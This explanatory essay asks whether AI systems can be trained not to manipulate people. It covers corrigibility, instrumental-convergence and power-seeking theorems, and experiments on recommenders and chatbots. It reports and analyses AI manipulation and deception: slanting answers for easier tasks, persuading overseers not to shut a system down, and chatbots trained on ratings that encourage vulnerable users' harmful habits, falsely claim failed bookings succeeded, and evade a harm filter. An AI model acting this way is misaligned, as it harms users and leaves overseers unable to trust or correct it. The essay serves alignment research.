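# Can an AI system be trained not to manipulate people? Whether "not manipulating" is a natural category

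## What would make "not manipulating" a natural category?

Manipulation is influence on a person that wrongs or misuses that person's judgement. Counsel is acceptable influence, such as informing, explaining or advising. The difference matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system whose results depend on people has a reason to influence them. In *User manipulation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that reliably carries out its users' instructions and so, by default, will predict more success if they give it easier ones. "User" here means anyone whose beliefs, wishes or instructions the system can influence, including the programmers and overseers who can correct it.

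A rule against manipulation helps only if "not manipulating" is definite enough for a machine to learn and follow, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Some expect the difference between manipulation and advice to be a fairly simple fact about how one agent affects another, which any capable learner would find. Others expect it to depend so closely on human values that a system would need to know those values in detail to tell the two apart.

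### Learned behaviour, goals and corrigibility

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, from reward, or from both. To train a system on examples, developers collect inputs paired with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs match. To train it with reward, they let the system try out actions, a scoring procedure rates the results, and the algorithm makes highly rated actions more likely. Developers of language models use both methods. Either way, the system ends up with a rule that nobody wrote down, and people have to infer it from what the system does.

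Such a system's goal is an outcome that its choices tend to bring about. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the system to a chess program, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it calculates and picks moves that lead there. This doesn't require the program to have feelings about winning. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome.

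A system with the wrong goal does little lasting harm if people can still correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a powerful system that has no incentive to resist correction. A corrigible system, on their definition, meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
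- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems that it builds.

The condition about manipulation matters a great deal because a system could leave its shutdown button working and still persuade its programmers never to press it.

Corrigibility is appealing partly because it looks simple, but it can be simple only if the ban on manipulation it contains is simple too. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* argues that humans want friendship, justice, sweets and countless other particular things that no one knows how to specify, whereas "let yourself be steered by your creator" seems short and far less arbitrary. Even an alien building its own AI would want to know how to give it that property. But the creator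 is steering only if the creator's wishes are their own. If the system is allowed to shape those wishes, obeying them constrains it very little.

### What makes a category natural

A natural category has a short description in the terms a learner already uses to describe the world. Different learners independently arrive at it from the facts and extend it to new cases in the same way.

Categories that serve prediction tend to have all of these marks. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Unnatural Categories*, imagines a purple, egg-shaped, furred, opaque object. A learner that has handled many such objects can predict that this one will be flexible, but only by grouping it with the others, so any learner that makes such predictions will form roughly the same group. Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, gives a numerical example of the errors a bad grouping causes. Suppose that one cluster of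 things has measurements near (1, 2, 3) and another has measurements near (2, 4, 6). Someone puts both clusters under one name and sees a thing whose first measurement is 2. If they fill in the rest from the group's averages, they will predict 3 and 4.5. The right answers are near 4 and 6, and the error is the same whatever that person values.

Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. In one of his examples, people call a poison that destroys a kidney dangerous, but they call one that destroys most of the brain fatal, even though it leaves the body breathing. Both poisons destroy an organ, and predicting their effects doesn't require putting them in separate categories. People separate them because they care far more about brains than about kidneys. He also describes a patient whose cortex has mostly turned to fluid.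 No experiment will settle whether she is dead until people agree on which facts are morally relevant.

A category can still be natural when people care about it. Davis argues that values affect which features a person attends to, while the world determines where the clusters lie among those features. Sailors group dolphins with fish because of their fins and body shape, biologists group them with monkeys because of their ancestry, and both similarities are real. Manipulation is then a natural category if manipulative acts have something in common besides people's objection to them. If they do, a learner with no stake in human affairs might still find the category, much as a chemist with no fear of death could learn which substances kill.

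### Why human categories look simpler than they are

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake tiny pictures for real faces.

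Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answers that Hibbard confused a system's ability to tell two things apart with its sorting them as he wished. Suppose the training data are a few photographs of smiles labelled "yes", and photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". The concepts "a human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label, so the data don't favour either. An enormous number of other concepts fit too. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into yes and no. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others, determines which concept it learns.

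Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an old story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified another 100 without a mistake. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs were from cloudy days and the empty forest photographs were from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

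Yudkowsky argues that people overlook this problem because they rely partly on their own values to sort cases, without noticing. Hibbard could see at once that a molecular face was not the kind of smile he meant because he knew what he wanted the smiles for, but the labels did not contain that knowledge. Labels reflect only the considerations that affected the labelling. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would learn nothing about whether to switch off life support, because no one in ancient Greece was on life support with severe brain damage.

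The same thing could happen with manipulation. Suppose that labellers mark lies, threats and flattery as bad and plain explanations as good. Both "influence that misuses a person's judgement" and "influence that a labeller would notice and resent" fit their labels. But the two concepts classify messages differently when the labellers never saw that kind of message, or saw it and failed to recognise it as manipulative. For example, a message can consist entirely of true statements in an order chosen for its effect, and Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, does not regard truth as protection against manipulation.

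The counting argument has weakened since 2008. Language models now easily handle Yudkowsky's own example, correctly answering that molecular smiley faces are not what Hibbard wanted. Their inductive biases are evidently closer to human ones than the number of rival concepts would suggest, and that number alone predicts little about which concept a learner will pick. This is evidence against pessimism about all learned categories. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because people disagree about the hard cases and a system may benefit from a convenient interpretation of them.

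### Impact, important impact and influence

Yudkowsky later called categories that depend on human values "value-laden". Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines a category as value-laden when an agent could not reliably determine what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about what humans want and how that applies to the case.

The entry's main example is a cure for cancer that should have no important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone is probably unimportant, but a 5 per cent rise in serotonin that noticeably alters the patient's mood probably is important. An AI might predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell from biology alone which one matters. A full description of "important impact" in purely factual terms would have to be long, because it would have to cover whatever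 people care about.

"Impact" of any kind is a broader but much simpler category. A library of every possible book takes less information to specify than a library that holds one particular book, and it can likewise be easier to specify all changes than only the changes that matter. Designers could therefore ask for a cure with as few side effects of any sort as possible, and have the AI check the remaining ones with a human operator.

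For manipulation, the corresponding broad category is all influence on the user. A rule against all influence needs no theory of judgement or its misuse. Designers could compare the user's beliefs and wishes after the system acts with what they would have been had it done nothing, and penalise any difference. The rule would cover every case of manipulation, but it would also make the system useless, because a system that followed it strictly could not warn anyone of a danger or answer a question. Designers can do without most of a cancer cure's effects beyond those on the tumour, but the purpose of an explanation is to change the user's beliefs.

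In 2024, Max Harms, an alignment researcher, suggested a milder version as a stopgap, which would penalise only changes to the user's values. He admitted that even this would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks it would discourage more than Harms allows, because plain facts also change what people want. A patient who learns that a drug damages the liver may stop wanting the drug. After a reply from Harms, Byrnes granted that he had perhaps overstated this. His objection depends largely on whether the patient's values have changed or only the patient's plans.

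Having the machine check with its operator doesn't solve the problem either, since asking someone a question is another way to influence them. *Unnatural Categories* ends with a version of this problem. Yudkowsky imagines a reader who proposes that the machine settle doubtful cases by asking its programmer and seeing whether he says yes. He replies with a hint to look again at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". Each is another category the machine has to interpret, and a machine rewarded for getting a yes can gain by manipulating the person who gives it. A usable rule therefore has to cover less than "all influence", so that the machine can still give advice.

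### How the problem arose

The general worry about learned categories dates from Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, which do not discuss manipulation as a separate category. Manipulation entered the discussion through work on corrigibility. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the *Corrigibility* paper in October 2014 in *New paper*, which introduces the subject as "a new problem area". *User manipulation* describes the difficulty for users in general and attributes it to incentives, since a system with any goal whose achievement involves people will, by default, have a reason to optimise those people too.

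Whether non-manipulation depends on human values became a separate dispute a few years later. Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that strong corrigibility requires working out human values first, except in a few simple cases. He was examining Paul Christiano's more hopeful account of corrigibility, and Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely. Byrnes reviewed the proposals again in May 2026 and judged that the problem of distinguishing counsel from manipulation was still unsolved. He currently guesses that the distinction has no "True Name", John Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept when a system optimises hard against it.

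### Defining the line, learning it and keeping to it

The dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone can define the line between manipulation and advice, whether a system can learn it, and whether the system will still apply what it learned when manipulation would be advantageous.

Manipulation is hard to define even in a toy setting. Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts once, after which its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone. They represent a manipulative act as one that makes a press less likely than some default action would, but serves the agent's ordinary goal less well if nobody presses the button. They note that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent can meet it without manipulating anyone, for example by taking extra trouble to make its sub-agents corrigible, which reassures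 its programmers.

A concept can be learned without a definition. People recognise faces, and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, without being able to state the rule. An AI system might likewise learn from examples to distinguish manipulation from other influence, if its inductive bias favours the intended concept over similar ones. Even a perfect definition would not be enough, because the designers would still have to make it govern the system's choices.

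A separate difficulty arises when a system benefits from manipulating people. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent gains by changing its programmers' beliefs, but is penalized for whatever its utility function counts as deception, it has a reason to search for exotic ways of changing those beliefs that fall outside the definition. That search leads to the cases that the definition, or the training examples, covered worst. A system could therefore classify every ordinary example correctly and still fail once it had something to gain. The number of such cases depends on how natural the category is. Few acts lie near the border if manipulation and counsel form well-separated clusters, but a capable search will probably find many if the border depends on the details of what people value.

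## Why would an AI with a harmless goal manipulate people?

A system whose results depend on people has a reason to influence them even if its goal is harmless and does not mention them. The argument has five steps:

1. The system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. How well it does depends partly on what its users do, such as which instructions they give and whether they let it continue.
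3. What users do depends partly on what the system tells them.
4. The system can predict, at least roughly, how different messages would change their conduct.
5. So it will usually expect to do better by choosing its words for their effect on users than by choosing them only to be accurate and balanced.

Yudkowsky's example of a system that expects more success from easier instructions fits these steps. Its designers might well be pleased with it, since they built it to obey people. In his second example, an AI that wants to improve its own abilities has a reason, by default, to keep its programmers from interfering.

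A benevolent system has the incentive too. Its goals would at least include people being happy rather than miserable, so it would try to change their states of mind, and it would also need their cooperation. A medical assistant whose goal is a patient's recovery does better if the patient takes the tablets, and a frightening exaggeration might persuade the patient more reliably than an accurate account of the risks. If the assistant's goals are close to the patient's, it has fewer occasions to act against the patient's wishes, but its success still depends on what the patient does.

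### The easier instruction in numbers

Suppose that a manager wants an AI system to audit the company's invoices and can ask it to check either a sample or all of them. The system succeeds with probability 0.9 if it gets the easy instruction and 0.5 if it gets the hard one. It scores 1 for completing whatever the manager asks and 0 for failing. Before deciding, the manager asks it what each option would involve. After a neutral answer, the manager gives the easy instruction 40 per cent of the time. After a slanted answer, which dwells on the cost and delay of a full audit, the figure is 80 per cent. The system's chances of success are then:

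- Neutral answer: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66
- Slanted answer: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The gain of 0.16 is the product of two differences. Slanting raises the probability of the easy instruction by 0.4, and the easy instruction raises the probability of success by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. As long as slanting changes what the manager does, the gain is zero only if the system expects to do equally well with either instruction. If it expected to do better with the full audit, it would gain by slanting its answer the other way.

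This calculation doesn't include the manager's interests. Suppose a completed sample is worth 1 to the company and a completed full audit is worth 3. The company can then expect 1.26 after a neutral answer and only 1.02 after a slanted one, so slanting the answer raises the system's score but hurts the company. If a full audit is worth only 1.2, slanting helps the company too, raising its expected value from 0.72 to 0.84. The system's score is the same in both cases, so it has the same reason to slant the answer.

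### Strategies that serve many goals

The audit involves one system with one kind of goal, but the broader claim is that systems with very different goals would share the incentive. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a simply described class of strategies, X, a convergent instrumental strategy if the best strategy for most compactly describable goals falls inside X. As a rough test, the entry suggests taking all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as utility functions, and asking whether at least 90 per cent of them seem to call for a strategy in X. The threshold is arbitrary, and the answer is a matter of judgement because nobody can run the test.

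For example, a traveller who finds metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet doesn't need to know what they were for to infer that someone built them, because almost any large project benefits from moving matter and energy efficiently.

An agent can follow a convergent strategy without valuing it for its own sake. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane bought a ticket, but only because they wanted to go somewhere. In the same way, a system could manipulate people without having any goal that refers to manipulation, so someone who inspected the audit system's goal would find only "complete the task".

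However, a strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just useful. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco gets you there, but it isn't a good strategy if someone else sells one for $400. To show that manipulation is convergent, you would have to show that honest alternatives do worse for most goals. A claim like this is easier to believe about a broad class of strategies, such as influencing the people who affect your results, than about a narrow one, such as deceiving them.

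Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists several forms of manipulation as plausibly or probably convergent. An AI might persuade its programmers not to shut it down, or convince them that its current goal is good for them. It might also make the people who control it feel happy or satisfied at moments chosen to reinforce the thinking it wants from them. The entry also lists strategies that need no persuasion, such as keeping a copy running elsewhere. It gives no proof that any of these strategies is convergent.

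### What the formal results support

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove claims about convergence mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made of separate regions. An agent has a pool of resources and can act in each region, where some actions use up resources and others produce more. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources at the start but eventually returns them all and produces extra, such as building solar panels.

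"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves a result about regions whose condition makes no difference to the agent's goal. If the agent can get more resources from such a region than it uses to get them, and the surplus would support a plan elsewhere that beats anything it could do without outside resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds anything it could lose there. An agent that is indifferent to people therefore doesn't leave them alone, and it trades with them only while trade yields more than taking what they have.

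A persuasive message fits this pattern if a user's cooperation counts as a resource, because the message uses almost no resources and may produce some cooperation. But the model doesn't separately describe how other minds respond to messages. Under its assumptions, the agent can predict the results of its actions whether or not a region contains other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention manipulation only in an informal remark that if operators make a mistake in specifying a system's goal, the system could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them so that they don't change the goal.

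Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total reward that the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

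Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can instead settle in the better of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that an agent tends to do better by keeping its options open. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reward functions made by reshuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent gets 3 for being shut down, 2 for each of two states in a room on the left, and 1 for each of two states in a room on the right. It will choose shutdown. But if the 3 swaps places with one of the 2s, it will go left, and if the 3 swaps places with one of the 1s, it will go right.

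If a programmer is about to press the shutdown button, talking them out of it leaves the agent more possible futures. But the theorem compares only the futures that actions lead to, so it can't be used to predict whether the agent would persuade the programmer, disable the button, or work so well that nobody wants to press it. Turner and colleagues also study optimal policies and leave it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that systems actually learn.

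### The cost of talking

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time improving its mind or hoarding resources.

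This is a good reply to the claim that almost any agent would try to acquire vast resources. It is much weaker against the claim that an agent would manipulate people, because manipulation takes little extra effort for a system that already talks to them. The audit system has to give the manager some answer, and a slanted one takes no more effort than a neutral one. Even the agent fetching milk could save time by persuading you that you would like the nearer shop's brand just as much.

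The main remaining drawback of slanting is the risk that the user notices. Suppose a manager who detects the slant cancels the job and the system scores nothing. Slanting then raises the system's expected score only if the chance of detection is below 1 − 0.66/0.82, or about 20 per cent. The risk of detection therefore deters slanting when users can check what the system tells them, but does little when they can't.

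### Random goals and the assumption about results

Gallow raises a deeper problem by modelling a superintelligent agent, about whose desires we know nothing, as having desires drawn at random. The draw gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much the agent wants it, with no bias towards any outcome. He proves that in any one-off decision between two actions with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In the audit, it is therefore as likely to prefer the neutral answer as the slanted one.

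This is partly because many random goals favour the full audit, so an agent with one of these goals has no reason to slant its answer towards the sample. But if the agent can also slant its answer towards the full audit, one of the slanted answers will make its preferred instruction more likely, whichever instruction that is. If it cares only about which instruction it gets and whether it succeeds, the neutral answer is then never its best option, barring an exact tie. So most goals of this kind give the agent some reason to influence the manager, although the direction depends on the goal.

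The agent might also care about how it got the instruction, in which case the neutral answer can be best. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if different actions could lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if the description of each outcome includes the action that led to it. He argues that real agents face grand-world decisions, because we have no right to assume that an agent doesn't care what it does along the way. If he is right, the five-step argument must also assume that the system cares mainly about results.

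That assumption is reasonable for a system rewarded only for completing tasks. Nobody draws its goal at random, and it gets the same reward however it got the instruction. Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, though he sets the point aside. The assumption is weaker for a system also rewarded for honesty.

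Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others. It is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, which slightly favours influence that makes users more predictable, such as getting a manager to give one instruction 80 per cent of the time rather than 40. In many decisions it is also biased towards preserving its current desires, and Gallow accepts that it may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires. But he warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, though they will very probably pick neither.

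*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence claim against critics including Gallow. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He proves that if one position offers every lottery available in another, plus others, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

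On this account, being able to manipulate people is useful for most goals. A system that can give only neutral answers produces the easy instruction 40 per cent of the time. If it can also slant them, it can produce any figure from 40 to 80 per cent by choosing at random between the two answers. Learning about users is also useful for most goals, since free information never reduces the range of available lotteries. But a system that can manipulate people won't necessarily do so. When it has to choose between a neutral and a slanted answer, each leads to a single lottery, so neither range contains the other. We then can't use Tarsney's result to predict its choice unless we know its goal.

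Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most wants the power to bring about the few good ones. He thinks convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power. An auditing assistant is far from that position, and the prediction that it would slant its answers relies on knowing its goal.

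### Whether other values hold the system back

David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticised the theorems in two papers, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the later paper he distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes the third claim, on which the catastrophic forecasts depend.

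Most of this objection is about scale, so it doesn't make manipulation in general less likely. A system can talk a manager out of a full audit without wanting power over humanity.

One of Thorstad's criticisms weakens the argument that a system would persuade people not to shut it down. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in for ever but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Their theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If so, designers could remove the danger by offering Dreamland to their systems. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, but this would mean that the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument relied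 on that number.

Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its actual rewards, not reshuffled versions of them. It matters what most reshufflings favour only if training could easily have produced those reshufflings. The audit example avoids both criticisms because it starts from a particular goal instead of counting states or goals.

Thorstad's point about competing values also applies to manipulation. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise see that a slanted answer would work but still give the neutral one. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up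 the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a language model doesn't treat the goal in its instructions as the only thing that matters. But it is weak evidence about manipulation, because the model was only describing what it would do, and infecting everyone with tumours is far more obviously wrong than stressing the cost of an audit.

Tarsney considers a similar possibility, that an agent is averse to a certain kind of act. If such an aversion can be strong enough, there is no strategy that every agent is certain to adopt. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. We usually do know something about an AI system's attitude to manipulation, because developers try to train systems not to do it. But an aversion only prevents manipulation if it outweighs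 the benefit. In the audit, an aversion equivalent to 0.05 points would still leave a net gain of 0.11 from slanting the answer.

### From influence to manipulation

The argument so far shows that the system has a reason to influence its users, but influence includes explanation and advice. The system has a reason to manipulate them only if manipulation works better than honest talk. Suppose the audit system frankly tells the manager that it completes 90 per cent of sample audits and only 50 per cent of full ones, and the manager then chooses the sample 70 per cent of the time. The system's chance of success is 0.78, and a slanted answer would add only 0.04. If the frank answer worked as well as the slanted one, the system would gain nothing by manipulating the manager.

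In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete influence over the order without manipulating anyone, because they can get any pizza by asking. The incentive to manipulate appears when people want different things and won't give way, or when the facts give them reason not to do what would serve the AI system's goal.

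Requiring a system to be honest can only reduce the messages it may choose from, so the best honest message can never score higher than the best message overall, once the score includes any later loss of trust. The two scores will often be equal, particularly if users can check the facts and will deal with the system again. When they are not equal, a system that selects messages only by score will choose the manipulative one.

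For the system to manipulate people, the gain must also exceed any penalty from its own values or its training. In the original example, where the alternative is the neutral answer, a penalty above 0.16 would be enough to prevent the slant if it applied every time. If it applies only when an overseer notices the slant, the system can gain by making the slant less noticeable.

Finally, the system needs enough foresight to predict how its words will affect people, or a training history that substitutes for that foresight. Arbital notes that reinforcement can lead to convergent strategies without planning, because training repeats whatever has worked before. If slanted answers happened to be followed by easier instructions and higher scores, training would make them more common, even if the system never represented the manager's state of mind.

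### What the argument does not cover

The argument doesn't apply to systems whose plans don't rely on affecting people and whose training doesn't reward effects on them. A chess program chooses moves for their effect on the board. A program that sorts photographs gains nothing by influencing anyone if its training scores it against fixed labels. Arbital also treats an agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects as an exception to the drive for resources. Such an agent would have less to gain from influencing people, although it might still benefit from an easier version of its task.

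The argument also doesn't cover manipulation that has other causes. A language model may pick up flattery or pressure by imitating human writing, and a person may instruct a system to manipulate someone else. Removing the incentive described here would not prevent either.

We also can't use the argument to predict how common manipulation will be. According to Arbital, convergence is a claim about what most possible agents would do by default, not a prediction of what any particular laboratory will build. How often real systems manipulate people depends on the goals training gives them, how well they predict their users, and how much better manipulation works than honesty.

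## Have trained systems been caught manipulating people?

Researchers have caught trained systems manipulating people, but in the best-controlled experiment another language model played the people. Cases with real people are fewer and harder to interpret.

Manipulation can arise in two ways. Reinforced manipulation becomes more common in training because it earns high ratings. Planned manipulation occurs when a system chooses to manipulate someone during a task because it expects this to help. The convergence argument mainly predicts planned manipulation, although reinforcement can produce the same behaviour without any foresight.

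### Early work on recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The researchers built a toy news site where simulated users grew more interested in a topic whenever the recommender put an article about it at the top. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster with the second method, but users' interests also changed faster and further, even though both methods used the same measure of success. The researchers then tried moving each recommender between copies of the environment so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused.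 This worked in two very simple tests but not on the toy news site. They measured any change in users, which is much broader than manipulation, and they noted that good arguments change people's preferences too. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem in recommenders in 2022.

### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Carroll also helped lead an early test with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another copy of Llama simulated the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead.

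The researchers trained the chatbot in rounds. In each round it held a batch of conversations, each only one or two exchanges long, and the simulated user scored its replies. The researchers picked the conversations with the highest and lowest scores and adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely. They then began another round with the new version, and stopped when the scores levelled off. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and it could find high-scoring replies only through random variation in what it wrote.

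The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit that the user wanted to indulge, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking tickets | Silence about an error in the booking tool, which the user could not see | To claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
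| Advice | A harmful choice by an undecided user, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks, so that many more users made the harmful choice |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in most of these conversations, although it gave some bad advice and already tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The researchers saw the same thing when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

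Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", which means getting good ratings by harmful means and covers more than manipulation. A false claim that a booking has gone through is manipulation on almost any definition, because the user's good rating depends on a false belief that the chatbot created. The therapy replies are less clear, because the user already wants a drink and the chatbot agrees, which some people would call flattery. The measured rates also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether most replies counted as harmful. The share of users who made the harmful choice in the advice setting doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers could read it directly from the simulation.

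### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Few real people would thank a therapist for telling them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy clients into a "gameable" group, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their bad habits, and a group who didn't. The chatbot saw notes on each client's background, with hints that gameable clients were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

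Even when only 2 per cent of clients were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while advising everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading with still smaller groups. It also persisted when the notes stopped calling gameable clients gullible, so the chatbot could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

Some invented numbers show why such a small group is enough. Suppose that gameable clients give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90 per cent of the time and to sound advice 40 per cent of the time. For everyone else the figures are 20 and 80 per cent. The chatbot's average rating is then:

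- Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214
- Sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.792
- Encouragement for gameable clients only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802

Targeting raises the average score by only 0.01, but it doesn't lower the score with the other clients. If the chatbot couldn't tell the groups apart, it would score best by giving everyone sound advice. The harm therefore depends on the chatbot knowing something about the person it is talking to, which also lets it give good personal advice.

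Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The researchers ran the trained chatbots through standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy. Scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had been gameable. When only 2 per cent of the users had been gameable, the scores matched those of the original model.

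### Safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they mixed existing safety data, which contained examples of good and bad replies, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

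The other remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before each round of training and rejected those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

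In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Such questions contain no false statement, and the filter often let them pass. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with something to gain would search for forms of influence outside its designers' definition of deception. In this case, random variation and ratings were enough to produce one without a deliberate search.

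The filter, GPT-4o-mini, recognised and removed most of the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter considered acceptable, yet it went on to produce replies that the filter would have rejected. So although GPT-4o-mini could identify plain cases of manipulation, using it to select the training data did not teach the chatbot to avoid them.

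### How far the experiment supports the general claim

The main weakness is that the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their experiment is good evidence about what training does if some users reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that simulated users are promising for training language models, but a simulation that is accurate for most purposes might still be wrong about how a gullible person would rate a dangerous reply.

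Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year that involved real people, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human ratings supply the reward, can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, but the result makes it less likely that the effect exists only in simulations.

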